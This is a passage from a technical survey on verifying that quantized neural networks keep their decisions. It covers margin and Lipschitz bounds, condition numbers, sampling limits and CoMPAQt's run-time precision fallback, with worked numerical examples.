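| Data | Every layer at 4 bits | Mixed precision | Trained to preserve advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 16.3% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
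| German Credit | 14.1% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 17.6% | 13.6% | 7.4% |

The method in the last column adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the quantized network when advice from the original network no longer works. It also learns which layers need more bits. On the Adult data, the failure rate rose to 12.0% when this term was removed, and to 8.9% when the term was kept but every layer had the same bit-width.

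Yahyati and colleagues also applied the margin test to the mixed-precision networks. On the Adult data, 71% of the recommended changes led to an input whose margin was more than twice the logit error, and none of these failed. They estimated the error by comparing the two networks at the same inputs, so a correct measurement makes failure mathematically impossible for inputs that pass, and the result isn't independent evidence for the test. The failure rate among inputs that didn't pass is more informative. It was 42%, so not passing indicates a risk of failure, but most of these inputs still kept their class.

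### Estimating the distance to the boundary

The margin alone doesn't show how far an input is from the boundary. That also depends on how quickly the gap between the top two logits, g, changes as the input moves. The gradient ∇g points in the direction of fastest increase, and its length ‖∇g‖ is the rate of change in that direction. If this rate stays constant, the distance to the boundary is

distance ≈ |g| / ‖∇g‖

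For example, a gap of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3 give a distance of 0.2. This is a *first-order* estimate because it treats the network as linear near the input. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact if no neuron switches on or off before the boundary. If one does switch and the gap then shrinks faster, the boundary is closer than the estimate. A third class may also overtake the top class before the second one does.

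The same reasoning can be used to estimate how far quantization moves the boundary. If it lowers the gap by 0.15, the boundary moves about 0.15 / 3 = 0.05 toward the input, a quarter of the way. Kiselev uses this ratio of movement to distance as a warning sign. At a single input, the gradient cancels out of the ratio, leaving 0.15 / 0.6, and an engineer who has run both networks on that input already knows whether the decision flipped. The gradient is useful for nearby inputs and for summaries over many inputs. In Kiselev's tests, the typical movement relative to the typical distance on calibration data correlated with the flip rate on new data, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.98.

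The estimate becomes a bound if, near a stretch of boundary, no logit error exceeds η and the gradient of the logit gap is never shorter than μ. The boundary can then move by at most about 2η/μ. With η = 0.05, that is 0.033 when μ is 3 but 1.0 when μ is 0.1, so the boundary can move furthest where the gap changes slowly. It is difficult to find values of η and μ that hold everywhere in the region, not just at measured points.

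Changes in the margin can also be a poor guide to where extra bits would help. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) describes a vision-language model answering yes-or-no questions. Four-bit weights shifted its scores noticeably, although only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. The researchers then used these shifts to choose which parts of the model to keep at 8 bits for each question, but this did no better than shuffled versions of the same choices.

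### Curvature of the loss

A different kind of estimate ranks layers instead of inputs. HAWQ, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more bits to layers where weight errors would raise the *loss* most. The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it is lower when a network assigns higher probabilities to the right answers. Near a minimum, small changes Δw in the weights raise it by about

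½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where H, the *Hessian*, is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves. If the curvature in some direction is 100, a weight error of 0.01 in that direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.005. With a curvature of 1, the same error adds only 0.00005, so that layer can use fewer bits. A 2020 version, HAWQ-V2, ranks layers by their average curvature instead of their sharpest.

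Calculating curvature takes a lot of computation, so newer methods try to avoid it. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) presents a screening method that uses only forward passes. It shortlisted precision settings about as good as those chosen using the Hessian, with less computation.

Rankings based on the loss can miss flipped decisions because a flip at the boundary barely affects the loss. If the probability of the right class falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, the decision changes, but the cross-entropy loss for that input rises by only ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. An error that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the loss by more than twice as much but leaves the decision unchanged. The loss is an average over many inputs, so a low loss doesn't guarantee the decision on any one of them. The mixed-precision networks in the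 recourse study used rankings in the style of HAWQ, and 11–14% of the advice still failed.

### Combining input changes with quantization error

Sometimes an engineer needs to know that a decision will stay the same under both quantization and a small change in the input, such as sensor noise. The effect of the input change is bounded by a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the gap between two logits by at most Lε.

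For a ReLU network, a valid L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Each factor is the *spectral norm* of the layer's weight matrix, except in the final layer, where it is the length of the difference between the two logits' weight vectors. Factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, for example, give an L of about 2. The method used to calculate the norms must never underestimate them, because an estimate that is too low would make the proof unsound.

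Once L is known, checking an input takes milliseconds, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). But L is often much too large, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the difference as much as it can for every input. Networks usually need special training to keep L small.

A quantized network can't use its own Lipschitz constant L. Rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the change per unit of distance has no useful limit. Murray, who studies floating-point rounding, instead uses the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding moves the outputs. The rounding bound has to hold at every input within ε of the original.

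The same approach works for quantization. Let m be the reference network's margin on an input x, and let η bound the logit error at every input within ε of x. On a nearby input x′, the winning class leads any rival in the reference network by at least m − Lε. Quantization can reduce this lead by a further 2η, so

quantized lead on x′ ≥ m − Lε − 2η

The quantized network must therefore give x′ the class that the reference network gives x whenever

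**m > Lε + 2η**

A device that runs only the quantized network can't read m. It reads the quantized margin m̂, which may exceed the reference margin by up to 2η. Replacing m with m̂ − 2η gives

**m̂ > Lε + 4η**

The proof now uses the error bound at x to go from the quantized network to the reference network, and again at x′ to go back. If the engineer only needs the reference network's prediction on x′, the second use is unnecessary and m̂ > Lε + 2η is enough.

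With L = 2, ε = 0.03 and η = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.16 for the reference margin and 0.26 for the quantized one. A margin of 0.20 would pass if it came from the reference network but fail if it came from the quantized one.

If L limits the change in each logit instead of the gap between them, the input term must be 2Lε. ε must also be measured in the same distance used to calculate L, usually Euclidean distance. In Euclidean distance, small changes to many pixels add up. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 3 of 255 brightness levels gives a distance of 28 × 3/255, or about 0.33. With L = 2, this can reduce the margin by up to about 0.66.

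For large models, the main obstacle is bounding the worst-case error η. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) derives the 2η condition for language models that accept or reject a clinical case, but gives no value for η because it lacks bounds for the individual layers.

### Condition numbers

An error bound for one input can be tighter than one for a whole region, because the sizes of the activations are known. Numerical analysts compute such bounds using *condition numbers*, which measure how much a calculation can magnify a relative error in its inputs.

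The condition number of a weighted sum is the sum of the products' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. If a neuron adds 10 and 9.9, the condition number is 1, so a 1% error in each product causes at most a 1% error in the result. If it adds 10 and −9.9, the result is 0.1 and the condition number is 19.9 / 0.1 = 199. The same 1% errors can change this result by 199%, which is enough to reverse its sign.

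El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, prove how these errors spread through a network. Leaving out products of small errors,

new relative error ≤ κ_f · κ_v · (rounding error in the sum + largest earlier relative error) + rounding error in the activation function

where κ_v is the condition number of the neuron's sum and κ_f that of its activation function. Ordinary ReLU and tanh neurons have a κ_f of at most 1 for small errors, so most of the magnification comes from sums whose terms nearly cancel. Multiplying the final relative error by the size of a logit gives an absolute error for the margin test. A 1% error on a logit of 5, for example, is 0.05.

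Over several layers, the bound multiplies the largest condition numbers together, so it has the same problem with depth as the interval bounds on quantization error.

El arar and colleagues use the theory to decide which sums need more precision. Their algorithm computes a layer in 8-bit floating point, estimates the condition numbers from the results, and recomputes the sensitive sums in 16 bits. This saves work only if few enough sums need recomputing. If the 8-bit pass takes half as much work as a full 16-bit pass, recomputing 30% of the sums brings the total to 80% of the work of the 16-bit pass, and recomputing more than half takes more work than using 16 bits from the start.

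The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the algorithm, which only approximates the condition numbers. Exact ones would take too much computation, so the algorithm replaces the numerator with a constant. It also ignores how much later layers magnify each error. In one test, a few neurons that should have had nonzero condition numbers came out as zero in 8 bits, so the algorithm would have left them at low precision.

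Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, apply a similar idea to transformers, but they take the next operation into account, because an inaccurate result matters little if that operation reduces its error. In the attention layers of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, they recomputed 0.9% of the attention scores in 32-bit precision. With 7-bit fractions for the rest, the output was as accurate as with 10-bit fractions throughout. Recomputing the same number of scores at random had no effect, and neither did recomputing those whose own condition numbers were largest. The method limits the error in each attention step, but not in the model's final output. It also covers only rounding as products are summed, so an engineer would have to analyse quantized weights and activations separately.

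### Comparing two networks' margins directly

The 2η in the margin condition covers the worst case, in which the errors in the two logits have opposite signs. Bounding the change in the gap between the logits directly gives a tighter test when the errors partly cancel.

*Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) bounds this risk for any two networks with the same inputs and classes. The *safety margin* between two classes is the ratio of their probabilities, and the *relative safety margin* is one network's safety margin divided by the other's. If a reference network gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its safety margin is 4. If the quantized network gives 0.75 and 0.25, its safety margin is 3, and the relative safety margin is 3/4.

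The logarithm of this number is the quantized network's logit gap minus the reference network's. Here it is ln(0.75), so the gap shrank by about 0.29.

The *local* version covers every input in a small region. Baninajjar and colleagues describe both networks with linear inequalities, constrain them to share an input, and use linear programming to find the smallest possible difference between their gaps. The method is sound but incomplete, because the inequalities allow behaviour that the real networks can't produce. As with error bounds, analysing the two networks separately gave looser results.

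If the gap can't shrink by more than r anywhere in the region, r can replace 2η in the combined condition, which becomes m > Lε + r. In the earlier example, 2η is 0.10 and the reference margin must exceed 0.16. If r is 0.04, the margin needs to exceed only 0.10.

Baninajjar and colleagues used the method to check whether one network's safety margins were at least as large as the other's throughout the region. They tested 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons and weights at several precisions. At most precisions, the original network had provably larger margins on more images than the quantized one did. The exceptions were 16-bit floating point on MNIST and 8-bit integers on CIFAR-10. With the smallest region, each image took about 15 seconds on MNIST and 33 seconds on CIFAR-10.

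Wearable devices might run quantized networks to detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats. In tests of such networks, the originals also usually had larger margins than the quantized versions. This helps explain why some earlier studies found that quantization preserved robustness. Those studies counted unchanged decisions, and a decision can stay the same while its margin shrinks.

### Limits from random samples

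When no proof is available, random testing can still limit the overall flip rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 samples and no flips, the rate at which this chance falls to 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the 95% upper limit is about 0.1%. A useful shortcut is 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million samples without a flip. A single flip in 3,000 samples would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

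The engineer must choose the network before looking at the samples. Trying six bit-widths and picking one that shows no flips creates six opportunities for a misleading result by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% by six, which raises the limit to about 0.16%.

The limit is valid only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples. In Kiselev's larger CIFAR-10 test, about 24.5% of low-margin images flipped, compared with about 0.5% of the others. If the share of low-margin images doubled to 40%, the overall flip rate would rise from 5.3% to about 10% without any change in the network. An attacker could raise the rate further by searching for inputs that flip. Even if the distribution stays the same, a low average rate does not guarantee that any particular input will keep its label.

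Sampling works better together with a margin test. Suppose a sound test certifies 90% of inputs. None of those can flip, so the engineer can draw all 3,000 samples from the other 10%. If none of them flips, the limit within that group is 0.1%, and the limit for all inputs is 0.01%. (If the 10% is itself an estimate, the calculation has to allow for its error too.)

Calibration data can also give a separate upper limit on the flip rate for each range of margins. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests such limits for altered images, but not for quantization. The limits averaged 27%, while the actual flip rate was 5.4%. A related certificate covered few images when the test images differed from the calibration data.

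*Randomized smoothing* uses sampling to certify one input at a time. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them, and takes the most common class. If that class has a probability p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the majority decision can't change within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

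In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reuse the original network's certificate for a quantized version. They estimate ζ, the probability that the two networks disagree on a noisy copy of the input. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that p − ζ then replaces p. If p is 0.90, ζ is 0.02 and σ is 0.5, the certified distance falls from 0.64 to 0.59. Estimating a small ζ takes relatively few samples, and the method was up to 4.1 times faster than certifying the quantized network from scratch.

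The certificate holds only with high probability. It also applies to the majority decision over many noisy copies of each input, so the device has to run the quantized network on every copy, which may take more computation than quantization saves.

If there are few possible inputs, an engineer can test them all. *Sketchpad* (2026) describes a vision-language model that does arithmetic using a fixed set of 2,446 images. The smallest margin was 3.02, so no decision can change unless some logit moves by at least 1.51. In the tests, processing the images in groups changed the 16-bit logits by at most 1.09, which is too little to change a decision. The complete check took three and a half minutes.

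### What each method can prove

| Method | Assumption | Output | Proof for a single input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order distance | The network is nearly linear around the input | Estimated distance to the boundary | No |
| Loss curvature, as in HAWQ | Small weight errors and representative data | Ranking of layers | No |
| Lipschitz constant with an error bound | L and η hold throughout the region | Margin above which the decision can't change | Yes |
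| Condition numbers | A valid model of rounding | Error bound for one input | Yes, unless the condition numbers are estimates |
| Relative safety margins (Baninajjar and colleagues) | Linear inequalities cover all behaviour of both networks | Largest change in the logit gap within a region | Yes |
| Total variation (Almeida Felicio) | Measurements from both models on the same text | Upper limit on the flip rate for that text | Only after running both models on it |
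| Random sampling | Independent samples from the distribution in use | Upper limit on the average flip rate, with 95% confidence | No |
| Randomized smoothing (Ugare and colleagues) | The device takes a majority vote over noisy copies | Distance within which the majority decision can't change | Yes, with high probability |
| Testing every input | A small, known set of inputs | Smallest margin in the set | Yes |

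## Can precision change at run time and stay sound?

A network can change its precision at run time and stay provably sound. One way is to prove a bound before deployment that covers every precision the device could select. Another is to let the device select any precision, check each answer, and rerun the network at higher precision whenever the check fails. The first approach is simple but gives loose bounds. The second saves more computation on average, though an input near a decision boundary can take more computation than running the reference network alone.

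### A bound for dynamic scales

Suppose an engineer has proved that no activation in a layer can exceed U in absolute value. A symmetric dynamic quantizer finds M, the largest absolute value for the current input, and sets the step to M/(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1). The largest activation then falls exactly on the last level, so nothing clips and every rounding error is at most half a step. Since M can't exceed U,

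rounding error ≤ M / (2(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)) ≤ U / (2(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1))

With U = 10, the error is at most 10/254 (about 0.039) at 8 bits and 10/14 (about 0.71) at 4 bits. If the largest activation for the current input is 2, these limits fall to about 0.008 and 0.14.

The range U has to hold for the quantized network, whose activations already contain errors from earlier layers. If the reference activations stay within 10 and earlier errors can shift them by up to 0.5, U is 10.5. The engineer therefore works forward through the network, using each layer's error bound to find the next layer's range. Zonotopes can compute both. When a neuron's value is rounded but not clamped, Debbas and colleagues keep its formula and add one noise symbol with a coefficient of half a step. The same method works for a dynamic scale if the coefficient is half the largest possible step.

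Like a dynamic scale, a static scale fitted to U never clips, and it has the same worst-case error. Dynamic scales therefore don't strengthen a proof made before deployment, but they do reduce the error on inputs whose activations stay well below U.

### One bound for every policy

A similar argument works for adaptive precision. The layer-by-layer error formula adds up the effects of incoming errors, weight changes and rounding, and a larger value for any of these can only raise the bound. Replacing each one with the largest value that any permitted bit-width produces therefore gives a bound that holds for every sequence of bit-widths, whether a written rule, a trained controller or an attacker chooses them. It would cover many cases, including the harmful controllers that Frank and Ardis trained and all of the roughly one quintillion ways to choose one of eight bit-widths for each of 20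 layers.

For activations, the lowest bit width gives the largest half-step. A weight's error, however, can be larger at a higher width, because a coarse grid may contain a value that a finer one misses. For example, a weight of 1/7 is exact on a signed 4-bit grid with a step of 1/7, but falls between two levels of an 8-bit grid with a step of 1/127. A sound bound therefore has to cover each weight's largest error across all the permitted widths.

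However, the bound is no tighter than one for a network that always uses the lowest precision. If a controller may choose between 4 and 8 bits, the proof assumes the 4-bit half-step, which is about 18 times the 8-bit one, even for layers that run at 8 bits.

A fixed bit budget tightens the error bound a little, because it prevents every layer from using the lowest width at once. Suppose three layers have activations between −1 and 1, and their rounding errors grow by factors of 4, 2 and 1 on the way to the output. The rounding error is at most 0.071 at 4 bits and 0.004 at 8 bits. If each layer may use either width, the bound that covers every policy is 7 × 0.071, or 0.50. If the three widths must add up to 20 bits, exactly one layer uses 4 bits. The bound is largest when that is the first layer, at 4 × 0.071 + 3 × 0.004, or about 0.30. With 8 bits in every layer it would be 0.03.

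### Different precision for different input regions

Another option is to split the input space before deployment and prove which precision is sound for each part. At run time, the device only has to check which part the input is in. For example, the unicycle controller's first coordinate needs 5 integer bits because it can reach 9.55, but the sign bit alone is enough while the coordinate stays between −0.6 and 1. A device could store one program for each case and switch between them with a single comparison.

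Rabe, Izycheva and Darulova developed this idea for numerical programs in *Regime Inference for Sound Floating-Point Optimizations*. They point out that if a sound optimizer can't improve a program over the whole input domain, it usually leaves the program unchanged, even though rounding errors may be much smaller in some parts of the domain than in others.

*Cost of Soundness in Mixed Precision Tuning* compares sound tools with unsound dynamic ones on a standard set of numerical programs. On small programs without loops or branches, sound tools that split the domain produced code that ran at least as fast as the unsound tools' code, though they took longer to find it. Sound tools that didn't split the domain were too conservative.

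This is encouraging for small controllers. Aster's results also support this, since it found a solution for an aircraft network only after Lohar and colleagues narrowed the range of one input. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each range in two gives 16 regions for a controller with four inputs, and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

### Computing the bound as the network runs

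A device can also compute an error bound for each input as it runs. The error formula in its earlier form needs the reference activations, which the device doesn't know. Rearranging it fixes this:

W̃x̃ − Wx = W(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x̃

The last term now contains only the quantized activations x̃, which the device has just computed. To keep the work small, it can track one number per layer, the largest error of any activation. Let A be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron in the layer, and D the largest sum of absolute weight errors. Both are constants. If the biases are exact,

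new error ≤ A · old error + D · (largest input activation) + s/2

Take A = 2, D = 0.01, an old error of 0.02 and 8-bit dynamic scales. If the activations before and after the layer reach 3 on the current input, the new error is at most 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.012 = 0.082. A proof made in advance for activations up to 10 would give a bound of 0.18. At the last layer, the device compares the margin with twice the error bound and raises the precision if the margin is too small. The bound grows by a factor of A in every layer, so this is practical only for shallow networks or those with small weights.

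Calver avoids the problem of depth by bounding each attention computation in a language model separately. For every new token, attention scores the stored *keys*, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the stored *values* using those weights. Calver keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values in the graphics processor's memory and the 16-bit originals in main memory.

If each stored value is off by at most η, their weighted average is also off by at most η, however long the text is. Errors in the keys are harder to bound because they change the weights. The system estimates which blocks of text hold 99.5% of the weight and fetches the original keys for those blocks, so key errors come only from the rest. If rounding changes no score by more than 0.18, a typical figure, the resulting error is at most about 0.6% of the length of the longest value vector. If a limit on the number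 of fetched blocks leaves more weight on 8-bit keys, the computed bound rises.

With texts of about 64,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model found 66% of the hidden facts at 16 bits. Quantization with the same number formats but without these checks reduced that to 5%. With Calver's system, the model again found 66%, and the system fell back to a full 16-bit calculation for only 1–2% of the attention computations.

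However, on a set of tasks with texts of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 6.9 percentage points lower than with the 16-bit cache. Calver attributes this to small errors in the 4-bit values, which passed the check at each step but built up across layers and tokens. Using 16-bit values reduced the gap to 0.4 points. The default settings also don't keep the total error below a fixed limit. They give a valid bound for each result, but rules of thumb determine when to fetch more data.

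With the checks, generating a token took 2.7 to 4.8 times as long as with an ordinary 16-bit cache, and the two copies of the stored keys and values together took up 156% of the usual memory. For very long texts, though, they took up less memory on the graphics processor than usual.

### CoMPAQt's thresholds

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen take a different approach with CoMPAQt, which guarantees the final decision of a classifier and needs almost no extra calculation to check it. For each class c, CoMPAQt computes a threshold d_c before deployment:

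d_c = the largest margin with which the quantized network outputs c on any input that the reference network puts in another class

If the quantized network outputs c with a margin above d_c, the reference network must output c too, because otherwise d_c would have been larger. The device only has to subtract the second-largest logit from the largest and compare the result with the stored value of d_c.

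This threshold is never higher than the 2η of the ordinary margin test, provided η holds over the same inputs, and it can be much lower. For the small 4-bit classifier from the first section, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that quantization can raise the first logit by at most 0.17 and lower the second by at most 0.06. These separate bounds allow a flip with a margin of up to 0.23, but checking all 256 possible quantized inputs shows that no flip to the first class has a margin above 0.057. The input (0.8, 0), which failed the ordinary margin test, has a quantized margin of about 0.12 and so passes this test.

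For larger networks, CoMPAQt finds the thresholds with MILP. It encodes both networks in one problem with the same input, which may be any point in the input space. One constraint requires the quantized network to output class c with a margin of at least d, and another requires the reference network to give some other class a logit at least as high as that of c. The solver then maximizes d.

Describing the quantized network exactly would make this far too slow. A reference neuron needs one binary variable to record whether its ReLU is on. An exact description of an 8-bit neuron needs ten: eight to identify one of its 256 levels and two for the flat sections at the ends, where values are clipped. CoMPAQt replaces the levels with a band that extends half a step above and below the unrounded value, so each neuron needs at most two binary variables. It needs only one if the neuron can't clip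 or if a slightly larger region adds little error.

The band includes values that the real network can't produce, so the solver may find a margin larger than that of any real flip. This can make a threshold too high but never too low. The same is true when the solver reaches its 1.5-hour time limit, because it can still report an upper bound on d.

CoMPAQt also limits how far each quantized neuron can be from its counterpart in the reference network. In the small example, the first hidden neuron's difference lies between −0.07 and 0.11. These constraints rule out combinations of values that the two networks could never reach on the same input. For one 16-bit network, they lowered the average threshold from 5.54 to 0.23.

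### Raising the precision when the margin is too small

The engineer prepares several quantized versions of the network, for example at 8, 12 and 16 bits, and computes thresholds for each one. For every input, the device then works as follows:

1. Run the lowest-precision version and find its class and margin.
2. If the margin exceeds that version's threshold for the class, return the class.
3. Otherwise, look for the next version whose threshold is below the current margin, run it, and go back to step 2.
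4. If there is no such version, run the reference network and return its class.

In an example from the paper, the thresholds for one class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits. The 8-bit network outputs this class with a margin of 2, which is too small to accept. This margin is also below 5, so the device skips the 12-bit network and runs the 16-bit one. If that network's margin is above 1, the device returns its class. Otherwise it runs the reference network.

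Skipping the 12-bit network relies on a guess that its margin would also be about 2. If the guess is wrong, the device does some unnecessary work, but the answer is still safe. The proof depends only on the test in step 2 and the fallback in step 4, so a learned controller could choose which version to run next without any proof about the controller.

The fallback also lets CoMPAQt guarantee agreement at the decision boundary. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) has a similar aim but uses a fixed precision, the minimum that keeps the winning class ahead whatever the exact logits are. In a continuous input space, a fixed precision can generally do this only for inputs some distance from the boundary.

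### How much computation it saves

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested CoMPAQt on MNIST and two personal datasets, Adult (for predicting income) and Credit (for predicting missed credit card payments). The networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer.

They counted the compute for a b-bit multiplication as b², which is 64 at 8 bits, 144 at 12 and 256 at 16. Each multiplication in the 32-bit reference network counts as 24², or 576, because a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision. The table shows networks quantized after training, with scales wide enough to prevent clipping. "Certified" means the margin exceeded the threshold, and compute is given as a percentage of the reference network's.

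| Network | Same class as reference, 8 bits | Certified, 8 bits | Certified, 12 bits | Average cost, starting at 8 bits | Average cost, starting at 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 × 50 | 98.7% | 64.1% | 96.3% | 21% | 27% |
| Adult, convolutional | 97.0% | 59.6% | 96.6% | 22% | 27% |
| Credit, 2 × 50 | 99.8% | 80.8% | 99.0% | 16% | 25% |
| Credit, convolutional | 99.5% | 75.3% | 98.7% | 18% | 26% |
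| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 98.7% | 14.0% | 91.0% | 37% | 31% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.0% | 15.0% | 94.9% | 34% | 27% |

Across all 12 settings for this kind of quantization, including some with clipping, an average of 54.7% of test inputs passed at 8 bits and 99.2% at 16. (For 12 bits the paper's text gives 90.4%, but the individual results average 95.4%.) The 8-bit MNIST networks did much worse. On one of them, with scales based on training data, only 7.1% of images passed. But 98.7% of its decisions matched the reference network's, so nearly all the images that failed would have kept their class.

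Starting at 12 bits was therefore more efficient for MNIST. With the first MNIST network in the table, the 8-bit attempt uses 64 units for every image. About 86% of images then need the 12-bit network, which adds an average of 124 units across all images, and about 9% need the 16-bit network, which adds 23. The total is about 211 units per image, compared with about 178 when the device skips the 8-bit attempt.

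CoMPAQt reduced the computation needed for multiplications by a factor of 3.8, averaged over the starting precisions and two quantization methods, while guaranteeing the same class as the reference network on every input. It needed 1.4 times as much computation as ordinary quantization at the same starting precision, which had no guarantee and usually changed a few decisions. Simulating rounding during training helped, for example by raising the share of inputs that passed at 8 bits from 75.3% to 95.5% on the convolutional Credit network.

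The guarantee also holds for unusual inputs, because the thresholds cover the whole input space. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added snow, blur, noise and compression defects to the MNIST images, average resource use hardly changed.

The savings on a real device could be smaller. The paper estimates them from bit-widths and doesn't measure running time or energy. An ordinary processor would probably run the 12-bit network with 16-bit instructions, which would remove much of its advantage. Storing all four versions takes 8 + 12 + 16 + 32 = 68 bits per weight, more than twice as much as the reference network alone. The method therefore suits devices that have memory to spare but need to save power.

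Scaling up is a bigger obstacle. Even for networks this small, the solver often ran for its full 1.5-hour limit on 32 processor cores, and each class needs its own threshold at each precision. Covering every possible input is much harder than covering a small region around one image, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof also relies on exact arithmetic in the reference network, which a real chip doesn't provide.

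### Avoiding aircraft collisions

Small differences can matter more when a network's decisions affect its later inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated an aircraft that chooses once a second whether to keep its course or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The aircraft used five small classifiers based on ACAS Xu, each with two hidden layers of 25 neurons.

Consecutive inputs are similar in this setting, so the device starts at the precision that worked for the last input, or at a lower one if the last margin was large enough, instead of always starting at the lowest. In one simulation, it used the 8-bit network for 41% of the decisions, the 12-bit network for 51% and the 16-bit network for 8%, and it never used the reference network.

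Over 10,000 simulations of 300 seconds, the aircraft always followed the same path as with the reference networks, using about a sixth of the computation for multiplication. Ordinary quantization led to different paths, with an average difference of 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 18,202 at 12, 72,104 at 8 and 1,295,527 at 4. A single changed turn puts the aircraft in a different position, which changes every later input. The average deviation of 65.83 miles given for ordinary quantization in the paper's summary comes almost entirely from the 4-bit networks.

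Taking a different path from the reference networks isn't necessarily dangerous. In the simulation the paper shows in detail, the 4-bit networks brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other, while the 8-bit networks took another route but kept a safe distance. CoMPAQt guarantees the same path as the reference networks, so it will also steer toward a collision if those networks do.

### An ensemble without the reference network

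Some devices can't store or run a high-precision network. For these, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose an ensemble of up to four low-precision networks. The engineer trains three more networks the same way as the original but from different random starting points, quantizes all four, and computes thresholds for each. The device runs them in turn until one passes its own test. If none does, the device returns the first network's answer with a warning.

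On the convolutional Credit network at 8 bits, the share of inputs that passed rose from 94.8% with one network to 99.97% with four. Most inputs needed only the first network, so the average computation was just 9% higher than with that network alone.

The ensemble guarantees only that quantization didn't change the decision of the network that gave the answer. If the second network passes its test, its answer matches that of its own high-precision version. The original reference network may still give a different answer, because two networks trained from different starting points can classify the same input differently.

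### Computing only as many digits as needed

CoMPAQt repeats the whole calculation when it needs more precision. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) describes *lazy arithmetic*, which extends the original calculation instead. Lazy arithmetic computes the most significant part of each number first, and the rest only if a later step needs it.

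Many steps in a network need little information about their inputs. ReLU, for example, outputs zero for any negative sum, whatever its exact value. If the first part of a sum shows that the total lies between −3.5 and −2.5, the device can stop there. If the total lies between −0.4 and 0.6, its sign is still unknown, so the device computes the next part to narrow the range. Each comparison uses only the precision it needs, and the result is the same as in exact arithmetic.

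Ordinary addition starts from the last digit, because a carry can change all the digits before it. One of the methods that Kushner and colleagues are building into hardware avoids this by using the digits −1, 0 and 1. A later −1 can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high, so the device can produce the first digit before it has computed the rest.

They tested the approach on an image classifier, using 8-bit floating-point numbers as the parts. Comparisons needed 1.095 parts on average, and 92.3% needed only one. Convolutional layers with ReLU never needed more than two. *Max pooling*, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations, needed more than one part in 18.3% of comparisons and as many as 1,151 in the worst case. The longest calculations came from exact ties, where extra digits can never show that one value is larger.

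These results come from one example network, and Kushner and colleagues present the work as unfinished. The method has significant overhead in software, so they are designing a chip for it. They haven't reported running times. Still, the method raises precision only for the individual calculations that need it, while CoMPAQt has to rerun the whole network.

### The worst-case running time

All of these run-time checks make the amount of computation depend on the input. With CoMPAQt, an input that fails at 8, 12 and 16 bits takes 64 + 144 + 256 + 576 = 1,040 units of computation, 1.8 times as much as running the reference network alone. An input whose 8-bit margin is below every threshold skips the middle steps and takes 640 units, still 11% more than the reference network.

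Average computation can therefore fall a lot even though the worst case rises. With just an 8-bit network and the reference network, the average is 64 + 576p, where p is the share of inputs that need the reference network. This is less than running the reference network on every input as long as p is below 8/9, or about 89%. But a controller that must respond within a fixed time has to allow for the full 640 on every input, so it can save energy this way but can't use a slower chip.

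Averages can also mislead because difficult inputs may come one after another. An aircraft flying along a decision boundary could produce low margins for many seconds. The version of CoMPAQt for consecutive inputs handles this fairly well because, after falling back to the reference network, it usually starts there on the next input, which takes 576 units of computation instead of 1,040.

An engineer can limit the computation time by giving up the guarantee on some inputs. An ensemble of four 8-bit networks never uses more than 256 units of computation, less than half as much as the reference network, but some answers come with a warning instead of a guarantee. Lazy arithmetic needs a similar limit, because a device can't compute 1,151 parts for every tie. When the device reaches the limit, it has to either report that the comparison is undecided or follow a fixed rule for near-ties, which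 the proof must then include.

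## Does the proof hold on the real device?

Many proofs about neural networks, including CoMPAQt's, assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. Such a proof holds on a device only if its margin is large enough to cover the rounding error, and checking this requires a bound on that error.

### Why the order of addition matters

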